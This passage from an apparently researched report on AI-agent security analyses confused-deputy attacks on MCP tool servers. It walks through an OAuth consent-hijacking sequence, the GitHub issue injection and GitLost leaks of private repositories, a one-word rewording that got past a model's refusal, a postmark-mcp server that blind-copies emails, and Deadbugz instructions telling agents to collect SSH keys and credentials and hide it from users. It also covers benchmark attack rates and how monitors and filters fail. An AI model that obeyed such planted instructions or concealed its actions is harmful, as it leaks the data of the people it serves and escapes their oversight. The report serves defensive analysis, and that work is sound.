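Whether a hijacked agent is a confused deputy depends on the definition. Siu and colleagues' formula excludes it, but Miller and colleagues' broader definition includes any deputy that somebody has manipulated into using its authority inappropriately. The broader definition also reflects a real similarity between Hardy's story and the GitHub attack. In Hardy's story, the operators supplied the authority and the user supplied the file name, just as in the GitHub attack the developer supplies the authority and the stranger chooses the repository and text.

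A hijacked agent differs from the traditional confused deputy in at least two ways. According to *Silent Egress* (2026), the ambiguity in the traditional case is about which party the deputy serves, while with an agent it is about what that party intended. The other difference is in how the two are built, and it matters more for the remedy. Hardy's compiler had one piece of code for statistics and another for debugging output, and its programmers knew whose authority each should use. They lacked only a way to tell the operating system. An agent has no separate piece of code for strangers' requests, because one model reads everything and produces every call.

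An attacker can also claim authority that the user never gave. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) reports a test with 8,400 emails, some neutral and some that appealed to an earlier agreement or a company policy. Whether an agent should act on such an email depends on what its user has delegated, and a filter that reads only the email lacks that information. Prompt Guard 2, a filter from Meta, rated an email that claimed authority as more suspicious than a neutral one only about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

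### How one client can use another's consent

*Security Best Practices*, the official security guidance for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), uses "confused deputy" for a problem with OAuth, the standard that lets a user authorize a program to use an account without giving it the password. The guidance describes a proxy server that connects many MCP clients to another company's service. The proxy identifies itself to that service with one fixed client ID, whichever client is using it.

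The attack proceeds as follows:

1. The user connects an ordinary client through the proxy. The outside service asks whether the proxy may use the account, the user agrees, and the service stores a cookie in the browser to remember this.
2. The attacker registers a new client with the proxy, which accepts registrations automatically. The registration gives the attacker's own web address as the place to send the result.
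3. The attacker sends the user a link that starts an authorization request for the new client.
4. The user clicks the link. The service finds its cookie, concludes that the user has already approved the proxy, and skips the consent screen.
5. The service sends the proxy a code, which the proxy exchanges for a token. The proxy then issues a code of its own and sends it to the attacker's address.
6. The attacker exchanges that code for a token to the proxy, and can now use the outside service as the user.

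The user approved the proxy for one client, but the service cannot tell the proxy's clients apart, so the attacker can exploit that approval. As in cross-site request forgery, the browser sends evidence of the user's approval with a request the attacker wrote. A sandbox around a tool on the user's laptop would not prevent this attack, because the whole exchange runs through the browser and remote servers.

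The attack works only if the proxy has a fixed client ID, the proxy lets clients register themselves, the outside service stores consent in a cookie, and the proxy does not require separate consent for each client. MCP's July 2026 version deprecated this kind of automatic registration, but the attack still works against proxies that support it.

#### The specification's remedies

The main remedy removes the last condition by requiring the proxy to keep a record of which clients each user has approved and check it before sending the user to the outside service. If the user has not approved the client, the proxy must show a consent page with the client's name, the access it requests and the address that will receive the tokens. That address must match the registered one exactly.

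The proxy ties the user's approval to the later response with a random value, and it must not set the cookie for that value until the user has approved. Otherwise an attacker could craft a request that bypasses the approval page. The page can also create a second confused deputy if it lacks its own protection against cross-site request forgery. Cloudflare's *Securing MCP server* warns that an attacker can then trick the user into approving a malicious client.

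The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has rules on tokens that guard against related mistakes. Its *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a client to name the server when it requests a token, so that the server can recognize tokens meant for it. This binding to an "audience" prevents someone who obtains a token for one service from using it at another. A server also may not pass a client's token to the next service, because that service might treat the token as proof that the server had checked the request, and its logs could attribute the request to the wrong program.

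These rules cover which client is calling and which service its token is for. They do not help with a hijacked agent, because its harmful call comes from the client the user approved and carries a token for the right server.

### Servers that do not check who is calling

Many servers fall short of these rules. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40.55% of the 7,973 live remote servers it found offered their tools without any authentication. The Model Context Protocol makes authorization optional, and most of the open servers sampled were tests or demonstrations. But one was a company's internal customer database, and anyone who could connect to it could query more than 5,000 records.

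The researchers then tested 119 servers that use OAuth and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. Eighty-one of the servers also acted as clients of another service, which is the proxy's position in the consent attack. The sample was not random, because Zhou and colleagues needed to automate the tests and so kept only servers that let clients register themselves, then dropped those they could not reach or log in to. The result shows that flaws are common among such servers, but it is weaker evidence about other servers.

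A related fault arises when a server obtains authorization once and then uses it for every caller. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) calls this caller identity confusion. In one of its examples, a server for the workplace chat service Slack logs in at startup with a powerful token and uses that token for every later call, whoever makes it. Anyone who can reach the server can then read and post messages without having the token. As in the salary case, the caller lacks a right that the server has.

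To measure how common the fault is, they wrote a program that finds where a tool call enters a server's source code. It follows each path from there to a sensitive operation, such as running a command or opening a file, and looks for an authorization check on the way. If the code contains a check but its effect is unclear, the program runs the tool and tests whether the operation succeeds.

They applied it to 6,137 servers and classed 2,846 (46.4%) as insecure. Among the insecure servers, they count 1,279 cases with no authorization check, 242 in which the server checks once and stores the result, and 1,639 in which it checks during operation but only partially or against shared state in memory. These add up to more than 2,846, so some servers must appear in more than one group. They also list 2,554 secure servers, which leaves about 700 in neither class.

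The attack requires that an outsider can send tool calls to the server after a legitimate user has authorized it. An outsider normally can't reach a local server that exchanges messages only with its host application, like the GitHub server in the running example. Huang, Dai and colleagues analyzed both local and remote servers, running them through a relay that makes any server callable in the same way. The 46.4% is therefore the share of server programs with a weakness in their code, and the share that an attacker could exploit as people actually run them is probably smaller.

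They attribute the fault to the servers' developers, not to the MCP specification. A developer can fix it by tying each authorization to the caller who obtained it and checking the caller on every call.

### Why capabilities alone do not cure a hijacked agent

Semgrep proposes applying Hardy's remedy to agents. A host that connects to servers for files, databases, email and shell commands gives the model all of their powers at once, so an instruction hidden in an email can start a shell command. An agent would instead request capabilities for each task. To summarize the first quarter's reports, it would get a capability to read one folder for five minutes. If a report contained an instruction to delete all files, the model might try to obey, but the server would refuse because the agent had no capability to delete anything.

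This works when the attack needs authority that the task does not. But many tasks need several capabilities. Suppose the developer asks the agent to read issue 12 in the private billing repository and propose a fix to a public library that the billing code uses. The agent needs one capability to read the private repository and another to write to the public one. A stranger has left a comment in the library asking that the description of any fix include the relevant billing code. If the model complies, it uses both capabilities within their limits, and the private code becomes public.

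A model can also pick the wrong capability. An agent that can post to both an internal and a public bug tracker might post a confidential report to the public one because it followed an instruction in a comment. Both capabilities are valid, and each refers to the correct destination.

Hardy's compiler avoided this because its programmers had decided in advance what each capability was for. A user could supply a capability for the debugging output, but could not make the compiler send that output to the statistics file. An agent's model makes that choice at every step, after reading the attacker's text. Miller and colleagues' advice to label each key with its purpose helps less with an agent, because the attacker can give instructions to the same model that has to follow the labels.

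#### A test of purpose-bound capabilities

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) presents a capability system for agents that delegate work to other agents, and proves where it must fail. Each capability records its holder, its purpose, the kinds of data and operations it covers, the destinations it allows, how many further delegations it permits, and whether it has been revoked. An agent that delegates a task cannot pass on more authority than it has. A monitor outside the model checks every action against these records.

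They tried it on five office tasks, including summarizing a contract and reviewing code. Planted instructions directed the agents to send data to an outside address, create a helper with wider rights, or act after the user had canceled the task. Two small open models proposed the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of 45 runs, and the monitor blocked every one. These rates are weak evidence of how the strongest current models would behave. The monitor was also certain to block the attacks, since each required something outside the grant.

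The harder test had 26 attacks, most of which stayed within the authority the agent had been granted. Without protection, 18 leaked data. With DelegateGuard, three did, the same number as with a plain list of permitted destinations. All three were in the code-review task, where the agent is allowed to post comments that outsiders can read, so it could reveal details of a secret vulnerability in a permitted comment.

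Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no monitor of this type can prevent such a leak, and the same reasoning applies to a sandbox. The monitor bases its decision on the holder, purpose, data label, operation, destination and chain of delegation, and ignores a message's content and size. If outsiders can read a permitted destination, a message containing a secret can match a harmless one on all six criteria, so the monitor must treat them the same way.

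The recorded purpose does not solve this problem, because the monitor compares the purpose stated for an action with the one in the grant but does not detect why the model is acting.

DelegateGuard's capabilities still blocked ten further attacks that a list of destinations could not stop. In these attacks, the agent either acted after the user had canceled the task or sent the wrong kind of data through a permitted tool. However, DelegateGuard's protection depended on careful grants. When the researchers added one outside web address to each grant for convenience, 30 of the 45 original attacks succeeded.

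A monitor that searched outgoing messages for the secret stopped every leak in the harder test, but it also blocked four of the five legitimate tasks, because those tasks had to send confidential content to the user or to an internal record. Tran-Truong and colleagues conclude that capabilities need a separate check on content wherever a permitted destination is open to outsiders.

Another approach is to divide capabilities among agents so that none holds a dangerous combination. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a system for coding agents that gives each role its own permissions. For example, the agent that edits code may write to a file that the agent running the tests may not change. A single policy for the whole task cannot make that distinction. Separate permissions limit what an attacker gains by steering either agent, but they don't help when one agent needs both private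 data and a public destination to do its job. CaMeL, which pairs two models with a custom interpreter, uses capabilities too, but also tracks data.

### The companion problem: Trojan horses

A tool written by a hostile author is a Trojan horse rather than a confused deputy. Hardy mentions this in passing as the "companion problem" of access-list systems. A program runs with the authority of the user who runs it, so a malicious program can use an honest user's authority for its author. It does what its author intended, whereas the Tymshare compiler was a legitimate program that a user misdirected.

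An attack can involve both a Trojan horse and a confused deputy. The clock server was a Trojan horse whose description led the model to redirect cryptocurrency payments, which made the agent a confused deputy in the broad sense of the term.

Better handling of names and authority does not stop a hostile program from misusing its access. Capabilities can still limit the damage, because a program given access to only one file cannot reach the user's other files.

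## How does injected text make a confined tool act against its owner?

Injected text changes which tool calls the model requests, and the tool server carries them out with the owner's token. In May 2025, two researchers at the Swiss company Invariant Labs demonstrated both steps on GitHub's tool server.

### The GitHub issue attack

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a user who has connected the GitHub MCP server to Claude Desktop, which runs Claude 4 Opus. The user owns several private repositories and a public one containing a Pac-Man game.

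The attacker files an issue in the public repository, complaining that the game's author deserves more recognition. The attacker asks for a section about the author, drawn from the README file (the introductory page) of every repository the author owns, and adds that the author does not care about privacy, according to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*.

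Later, the user asks the agent to look at the repository's open issues. The agent finds the planted issue and follows its instructions. It reads the private repositories, then opens a pull request in the public one that reveals a private project, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America. The agent had access to private data, a stranger's text and a way to publish. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" in *GitHub MCP Exploited*.

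| Step | Authority behind it | Why a container changes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker files the issue | The attacker's own GitHub account, since anyone may file issues in a public repository | The issue goes straight to GitHub. No program on the user's computer takes part |
| The server fetches the open issues | The user's token, to read a public repository | The user's task needs this connection, and the planted text arrives in GitHub's normal reply |
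| The server reads the private repositories | The user's token, which also covers private repositories | The request goes to the same address over an encrypted connection, and touches no local file |
| The server opens the pull request | The user's token, to write to the public repository | The private text leaves through the connection that brought the issues in |
| The attacker reads the pull request | None, since it is public | This happens on GitHub's website |

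The attacker never obtained the token, and every call the agent made was within the token's scope. The researchers, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner, conclude that the server's code is not at fault and that GitHub alone cannot solve the problem by patching the server. They are right about the general problem, but a server can at least withhold strangers' text from the model, and GitHub has since added an option to do this.

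By default, Claude Desktop asks for confirmation before each tool call, so the user also had a chance to intervene. But Milanta and Beurer-Kellner say many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

The researchers set up the repositories and the private data themselves, and they report no success rate. Their demonstration shows that the attack can work, but not how often.

### What GitHub has changed since

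GitHub's hosted server now scans the inputs of tool calls that involve public repositories. If it finds a secret, such as a token or a key, it blocks the call by default and offers the user a link to bypass the block. Private repositories covered by GitHub Advanced Security have the same protection by default. The scan can catch a leak that an alert for large transfers would miss.

The scan would not have caught any of the leaks that Invariant Labs reports. A salary, a plan to move abroad and most source code are not secrets in this sense. GitHub acknowledges in its announcement that the scan won't stop leaks of other data or leaks through channels it does not cover. GitHub announced the scan for the server it hosts, but the developer in the running example uses the local version.

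In May 2026, GitHub made generally available a similarly named feature that gives agents tools to check code for secrets before committing it (GitHub, 2026). These tools help developers avoid accidental leaks, but they do not block a hijacked agent's other calls.

Since December 2025, the server has by default stripped hidden text from issues and pull requests before the model reads them. This includes invisible characters and parts of code blocks that a browser would not display. The filter defeats attacks that rely on the user not seeing the instructions, but it would not have removed the text of the Pac-Man issue, which was in plain English.

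The other change, which GitHub (2025) calls lockdown mode, withholds content in a public repository unless its author has the right to push code there. It would have blocked the attacker's issue. But users have to turn it on, and it also hides legitimate bug reports filed by outsiders, which are a large part of why a project has a public issue tracker. GitHub's documentation lists sorting and labelling issues from all users as a reason to leave it off. Lockdown mode therefore does little for a developer who wants an agent to read strangers' bug reports.

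Lockdown mode itself has also had a flaw. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Github/Github-Mcp-Server package* (2026) reports that when several people used one copy of the server over the web, it kept the first user's credentials and used them to run the lockdown checks for everyone else. The Slack server in the previous section similarly used one login for every caller.

### A leak from inside the containers

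GitHub has gone further in Agentic Workflows, a product in preview since February 2026 that runs an agent automatically when something happens in a repository. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a design in which the agent runs in a container behind a firewall. A gateway in a separate container starts the tool servers and holds their tokens, so the agent never has them. The agent also cannot write to GitHub directly. It proposes changes, and after it exits, other programs check that the changes are of a permitted kind and number and remove any secrets.

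*GitLost* (Levi, July 2026) shows how the security company Noma Security still got private text out of such a workflow. The workflow started whenever someone assigned an issue. It could read the organization's other repositories, including private ones, and reply with a comment. The researchers filed an issue in a public repository, written as a note from a sales executive, that asked, among other things, what a private repository's README contained. The agent looked it up and answered in a public comment. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) notes that no human approves such an agent's actions.

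According to mcp.directory's *GitLost*, which examined the workflow's configuration, GitHub's tool server ran in a container in read-only mode, and the only change the agent could propose was a comment. The agent obtained the private text through a permitted read and disclosed it in a permitted comment. A rule limited the kind of action the agent could take, but not the text it could include.

GitHub's safeguards also included checks on the model's behavior. Levi tried several wordings and reports that adding the word "Additionally" led the model to answer where it would otherwise have refused. The evidence for this is Levi's own trials, and nobody has shown that the word matters elsewhere.

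Several developers objected that this was not a vulnerability in GitHub, because the researchers had given the workflow a token that covered private repositories. GitHub's documentation advises granting access only to the repositories a task needs. mcp.directory accepts these facts but replies that any demonstration has to set up the condition it tests. The objection limits the finding, because a workflow with access only to its own public repository would have had nothing private to leak. It is unknown how many organizations have made the same mistake. But in this case, containers, a firewall and hidden tokens did not prevent the leak when the workflow's token gave it more access than it needed.

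The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reported that GitHub had released no fix when Levi published. GitHub does have a filter, called integrity filtering, that hides content from less trusted authors. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* acknowledges that the filter "cannot prevent leaks across repos", because the system records which data is private but does not yet block it from leaving.

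### GrantBox: attacks on real tools

Invariant Labs and Noma each staged one leak. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, measured how often agents misuse their access across many tasks. Their test system, GrantBox, runs ten real MCP servers in a container. Together, the servers offer 122 tools that need sensitive access, such as those for managing Alibaba's cloud services, sending email, editing Notion pages and changing local files.

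The container protects the host machine and lets the researchers restore everything after an attack. But the servers can still reach outside services, and the researchers are testing that access.

The researchers built the test cases in these steps:

1. A program picked two to five servers at random, and a language model wrote an ordinary request that needed their tools. The 100 resulting requests needed 5.67 tools on average.
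2. The program and the model produced 50 malicious requests in the same way, using at most two servers each, since real attackers tend to prefer short routes.
3. The model rewrote each malicious request to give it a plausible reason and make it fit its surroundings.
4. For each ordinary request, the researchers chose five of the malicious ones at random and planted them in content the agent would encounter during the task. This gave 500 attack cases.

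Zhang and colleagues ran the 500 cases on each of four models (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3) in two modes. In step-by-step mode, the model chooses each tool after seeing the last result. In planning mode, it writes a complete plan before it starts. The attack succeeded in 90.55% of cases on average in step-by-step mode and 79.05% in planning mode. The researchers do not specify whether a case counts as a success once the agent makes the harmful call or only if the call takes effect.

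The table gives the simple average of the four models' rates for each type of harm.

| Type of harm | Step by step | With a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting infrastructure | 88.6% | 74.1% |
| Leaking data | 90.5% | 80.1% |
| Destroying data | 92.0% | 80.8% |
| Tampering with a workspace, such as mislabelling unfinished tasks | 93.9% | 83.6% |
| Exhausting resources | 83.2% | 74.6% |

A plan probably helps because it commits the model to a course of action before it reads the attacker's text. Gemini 3 Flash improved the most, with the attack success rate falling from 94.6% to 74.6%, while DeepSeek-V3 got slightly worse. Even the lowest rate in any category, for GPT-5 on resource exhaustion with a plan, was 65.5%.

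Zhang and colleagues say that models are more cautious about irreversible harm and often asked for confirmation before causing it. Their figures support this for infrastructure, but hardly for data destruction, which succeeded slightly more often than data leaks in both modes.

#### What the crafted attacks represent

GrantBox assumes an attacker who knows which tools an agent has and writes a believable request to use them. That is realistic for GitHub's server, because GitHub publishes its tool list. GrantBox tests agents without filters, permission checks or human approval, so their only protection is the model itself.

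The percentages don't measure how often attacks on agents succeed in ordinary use, where most documents contain no attack and many real attacks are cruder than these. The 500 cases reuse the same 50 malicious requests, so they provide less independent evidence than 500 cases with distinct requests would. However, the researchers did not refine their attacks against each model, as a determined attacker could.

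### How much models differ

Other tests give much lower figures, partly because they use different models and attacks. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026), an audit of agent frameworks, reports a test of 27 models. An attack counts as successful if the model issues the unauthorized call or produces a planted marker string, even though the test system blocks any real harm.

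The 12 cheaper models, of the kind a company might choose for heavy traffic, attempted the attacker's action at a mean rate of 0.603, compared with 0.189 for the 15 flagship models. GPT-4o mini attempted it every time, and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro never did. Both groups included models with high rates, so price only roughly predicts how often a model attempts the action. Mellafe Zuvic gives no confidence interval for the difference between the groups.

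This conflicts with a suggestion by Zhang and colleagues that more capable models are easier to manipulate because they follow complex instructions better. Their evidence is four models whose averages in step-by-step mode differ by less than nine percentage points, and one of the two they name as highly capable, Gemini 3 Flash, is built for speed. The 27-model test is better evidence, though it doesn't isolate capability from the other differences between cheap and flagship models.

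The wording of the attack can matter as much as the model. In a separate experiment, Mellafe Zuvic compared a crude injection with one that asked for the same action but presented it as a necessary part of the user's task. With the second wording, the rate rose from 0 to 0.571 for Google's small model Gemma 3 12B and from 0.027 to 0.459 for Mistral Large. A test with only the crude injection would have missed Gemma's vulnerability. All these attacks came from one author's collection and took place in a single exchange, so other collections could give different rates.

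#### Results for newer models

Developers of the leading models have reduced these rates considerably. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from the security firm Gray Swan. Strong attacks got past Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten, and 63% with 100. For the later Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic gives about 0.1% for a single attempt and 5 to 6% after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker adjusts the attack along the way. Gray Swan ran both benchmarks, but they may not be exactly the same test. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest rate so far on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection.

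OpenAI's results vary with the kind of tool use. On known attacks that arrive through connectors to outside services, GPT-5.6 Sol scored a perfect 1.000 for robustness, according to the security company NeuralTrust. On a harder test with search and function calls, which is closer to an agent's work, it scored 0.910. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, including those described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), so these figures do not cover the latest models.

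A model that resists injected text in one setting may not resist it in another. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%. The workflow in the GitLost demonstration also ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and it disclosed a private file in response to a politely worded issue.

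### Why a rate of 0.1% still matters

An attacker can file another issue at almost no cost. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.001, the formula gives 9.5% after 100 attempts and 63% after 1,000. The measured rate for Claude Opus 4.7 after 100 attempts was lower, at 5 to 6%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the formula gives 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100, compared with measured rates of 33.6% and 63%.

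The formula's estimate is too high because attempts are not independent. Some tasks are much easier to attack than others, and an attack that has failed on a hard task will probably fail there again. Suppose that attacks succeed 2% of the time on one task in 20 and never on the other 19. The average rate is still 0.1%, but 100 attempts succeed on only about 4% of tasks, and no number of attempts can succeed on more than 5%. An attacker who learns from each failure has the opposite effect, because later attempts become more likely to succeed. In these two sets of results, the differences between tasks seem to have had the larger effect, but we can't use the formula to predict what would happen after 1,000 attempts.

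Whether agents fail independently matters less to an attacker who targets many people. If 10,000 agents each read a planted text that works 0.1% of the time, an average of ten will follow it, whether or not their failures are related. The attacker may be satisfied with any of those ten. Many developers' agents may read the same issue in a widely used public repository, which gives an attacker this kind of reach.

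### Filters and fine-tuned defenses under adaptive attack

Developers often add a filter that looks for injections, or fine-tune a model to ignore instructions in the data it reads. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner report that many ready-made detectors missed their GitHub attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues, provides the broadest evidence on such defenses.

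Researchers usually test a new defense on a fixed set of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues argue that this test is too easy, because a real attacker can study the defense and design an attack for it. They took 12 published defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules), including both filters and fine-tuned models. They refined their attacks on these defenses using gradient descent, reinforcement learning, random search and human testers. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although the original evaluations of most of them had reported attack success rates near zero.

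Not every attacker could do the same, because gradient descent requires access to a model's internal parameters, which Anthropic and OpenAI do not release for their leading models. The other methods need many trial runs, but an attacker can do these in private. Anyone can connect GitHub's server to Claude Desktop on their own account and refine an issue until it works there. They can then post it where a victim's agent will read it, so the victim's side would see only one attempt.

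Current commercial models also use different defenses from these 12, so the 90% figure does not apply to Claude Opus 4.7. Its attack success rate of 5 to 6% after 100 adaptive attempts is far lower, but 100 attempts is few for an attacker who can automate the search. Anthropic writes that protection in the model "will never be 100% effective", so it does not rely on that protection alone.

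## How can a malicious tool server do harm without leaving its container?

A malicious tool server can do harm from inside its container in two ways. It can misuse its own access, for instance by sending the server's author a copy of each email. It can also return text that leads the model to misuse other tools, so the harm happens elsewhere. The first is a Trojan horse in Hardy's sense, and the second uses a Trojan horse to hijack the agent. Attackers tried the first on the public in September 2025 and the second in August 2026. A defense against one often does nothing to stop the other.

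### One added line in an email server

In 2025 Postmark, a service that sends email for other companies' software, put an experimental MCP server on GitHub so that agents could send email through it. Postmark had not published the server on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. On 15 September 2025, a user called phanpak uploaded a copy there under the same name, postmark-mcp. Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package. The copy's package file still named the original author, a designer at Postmark.

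The security company Koi, which exposed the package, found that the first fifteen versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News dates to 17 September, added one line that put an outside address in the blind-copy field of outgoing emails. This package turned malicious after two days, but Koi warns that a tool can be legitimate for months before it does so.

Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) reproduces the code of a later version, 1.0.18. One email passed through it like this:

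1. The agent calls the tool `sendEmail` with a recipient, a subject and a text. The tool has no argument for blind copies.
2. The server builds a request to Postmark from these arguments and adds the attacker's address as a blind-copy recipient.
3. The server sends the request to Postmark's API with the user's token.
4. Postmark delivers the email to the recipient and a copy to the attacker.
5. The server reports success to the agent. Its reply gives the message's ID, recipient and subject, and leaves out the copy.

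A second tool, for template emails, lacked the added line, so Koi exaggerated slightly in saying that the server copied every email.

Suppose the user had run this server in a container with no access to the user's files and an egress allowlist that contained only Postmark's API. The attacker would still have received the emails, because the blind copy is a field inside the encrypted request in step 3, the one connection the server needs for its work. The container would never have contacted the attacker's domain, because Postmark's servers delivered the copy. Snyk advises blocking that domain at egress, which is a sensible precaution in case the package also contacted it directly, but this would not have stopped the copies.

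Koi criticizes MCP servers for running without a sandbox. A container would have kept this server away from the user's other files, but the attacker did not need those files. The container's network allowlist would also have broken a legitimate feature, because the server downloads attachments from whatever web address the agent supplies. A user who wanted attachments would have had to widen the allowlist.

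Postmark has since introduced a setting that rejects API requests from outside a customer's approved network addresses. This helps against a thief who copies a token and uses it elsewhere, but not against a malicious server on the customer's machine, because its requests come from an approved address.

### How many people used the package

Koi reports 1,500 weekly downloads of postmark-mcp, and The Hacker News reports 1,643 in total. These figures are compatible because the package was on npm for only about ten days.

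Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* mentions 15,000 users, about 20% of them active, and 300 affected organizations. But 20% of 15,000 is 3,000. Koi reached 300 by taking 20% of 1,500, so the 15,000 figure looks like a mistake.

The figure of 300 organizations is a guess, and Koi presents it as one. Koi assumed that a fifth of the weekly downloads were in active use and that each organization sent 10 to 50 emails a day, which gives 3,000 to 15,000 copied emails daily. Nobody has published a count of the emails the attacker received. Some of the 1,643 downloads were of the clean versions. But when the author deleted the package from npm, installed copies stayed on users' computers and kept blind-copying emails to the attacker until the users noticed.

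### Where a check could have caught the copy

Whether a check could have caught the blind copy depends on where it sat.

| Position of the check | What it can read | Is the blind copy visible? |
|---|---|---|
| Between the agent and the server | The tool call and the server's reply | No |
| At the container's edge, without decryption | The destination and size of the traffic | No |
| At the container's edge, with decryption | The full request to Postmark | Yes, before delivery |
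| In Postmark's logs | The email as Postmark sent it | Yes, after delivery |

Many security products for agents inspect each tool call before it reaches the server, so they cannot detect what the server adds afterwards. No rule applied at that point could have distinguished the clean version of the server from the malicious one, because both would have received the same call and returned the same kind of reply. A human approving each call would have had the same problem, since the approval dialog would have shown an ordinary email to the intended recipient.

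A proxy on the far side of the server could have stopped the copy, provided that it decrypted the request and knew what the agent had asked for. Let R(c) be the set of recipients in the agent's call c, and R(q) the set of recipients in the server's request q to Postmark. The proxy lets the request through only if

R(q) ⊆ R(c).

For the clean version the two sets are equal. Version 1.0.16 added the attacker to R(q), so the proxy would have refused the request.

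The proxy can't simply forbid the server from adding anything, because even the non-malicious code adds fields that the agent never asked for, including a reply-to address and settings that track whether the email is opened. The proxy's author has to know which additions are harmless. For instance, the rule on recipients would miss a server that put the attacker's address in the reply-to field, because the attacker would receive only the replies. The proxy also has to match each request to a call, because a malicious server could send the attacker a separate email that no agent requested. Anthropic's proxy for Claude Cowork needed similar knowledge of one service, although it only had to compare tokens.

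Users can check Postmark's logs without installing new software, and both Koi and Postmark advise them to do so. The logs show the blind copy because Postmark needed the recipient's address to deliver it. By the time users see it there, the email has already gone, so the logs are useful mainly for finding out what leaked and which passwords to change.

### Deadbugz: instructions that appear after three calls

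The second route needs no access to anything valuable. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes a campaign that the company Pillar Security found in August 2026. The malicious server was named productivity-suite and offered two tools, one to format text and one to summarize it.

Both tools worked. The server counted each client's calls, and when a client asked for the list of tools after its third call, the server sent instructions for the agent in place of ordinary documentation. The instructions told the agent to look for SSH keys, Amazon cloud credentials, command history and the configuration of Kubernetes, a system for managing containers. They also told the agent to hide this from the user. A reviewer who tried each tool once would have received only the harmless descriptions.

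The attacker tried to spread the server through GitHub. Within 74 minutes on 10 August, one account opened 23 pull requests in unrelated AI and developer-tool projects. Seventeen added the remote server's address to a project's MCP configuration, four pointed to a hidden script on the local machine, and two were submissions to tool directories. When Fogel reviewed them, 19 were closed, four were still open, and nobody had merged any through GitHub. Fogel names no victim, though a maintainer could have copied in one of the changes by hand.

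A container around productivity-suite would have achieved little. In the 17 remote cases, the server ran on someone else's computer, outside any sandbox on the user's machine. Even the local script did not have to open a credentials file itself, because the instructions were for the agent to open it with its other tools. Sandboxing those other tools is more useful, because a path rule on the agent's file tool could have blocked access to the keys.

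Path rules help less when the attacker wants data that the agent's other tools are meant to read. In April 2025, according to Fogel, Invariant Labs demonstrated a harmless-looking server that later changed its tool's description and got an agent to send the user's WhatsApp history to an attacker through the user's own WhatsApp server. *Trivial Trojans* (2025) demonstrated a similar attack in which a weather server, adapted from examples in Anthropic's documentation, led the agent to fetch financial data from a legitimate banking server and pass it on.

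### Why separate containers do not separate the servers

A malicious tool server can influence calls to other servers even if each one runs in its own container and they are forbidden to communicate. The model reads the descriptions and results of all the servers in one context, and it chooses the calls to all of them. Text from a weather server can therefore change a call to a bank's server.

*Breaking the Protocol* (2026) identifies this as a gap in the MCP specification, which sets no limits on how one server's output may influence calls to another. It compares three settings:

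| Flow of data between servers | Attack success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted, as in MCP by default | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| Allowed if the user agrees | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Forbidden | 8.7% | 61.8% |

Strict separation works much better than separate containers because it restricts what passes through the model. But it also prevents agents from completing about a third of the tasks they otherwise could. A request such as "read the configuration file, then query the database it names" requires passing data from one server to another, and users connect several servers to one agent largely to make such requests.

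### Microsoft's invoice scenario

Microsoft (2026) published a detailed example of a poisoned tool description on 30 June 2026. Its incident-response team says attackers have used such techniques against a growing range of company agents, but the example is a composite with no named victim.

A finance team builds an agent to answer questions about suppliers. The agent can read the company's supplier records and email, and it calls an outside server that checks bank details. Someone changes the tool's description on that server but leaves its name and the summary shown to users the same. The new description contains an instruction to collect the last thirty unpaid invoices and attach a summary to each call, supposedly to help detect fraud. An analyst then asks a routine question. The agent gathers the invoices with the analyst's own permissions and sends them to the approved server, which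 returns a plausible answer and forwards the invoices to the attacker.

Among other controls, Microsoft recommends its data-loss software, which reads the arguments of tool calls and can block sensitive data. It could catch this attack because the agent itself puts the invoices into the call. It would have missed the postmark-mcp copy, which the server made after receiving the call. It also would not help if the analyst had a good reason to send invoice details to the server and the server then leaked them.

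*Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (Rashidi, 2026) gives an even plainer example of the difference. The description of a unit-conversion tool contains an instruction to blind-copy the attacker whenever the model uses another server's email tool. The attacker's aim is the same as in the postmark-mcp case, but here the model adds the extra recipient in its call to a legitimate email server, so a check on that call can detect it.

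### How often agents obey a server that turns hostile

Fogel confirmed that productivity-suite changed its instructions, but did not measure whether agents followed them. In a related test, *TrustShiftProbe* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, 360 tasks in areas such as finance and code management. The servers returned accurate results for a number of calls and then began to tamper with their output, without changing the tool descriptions.

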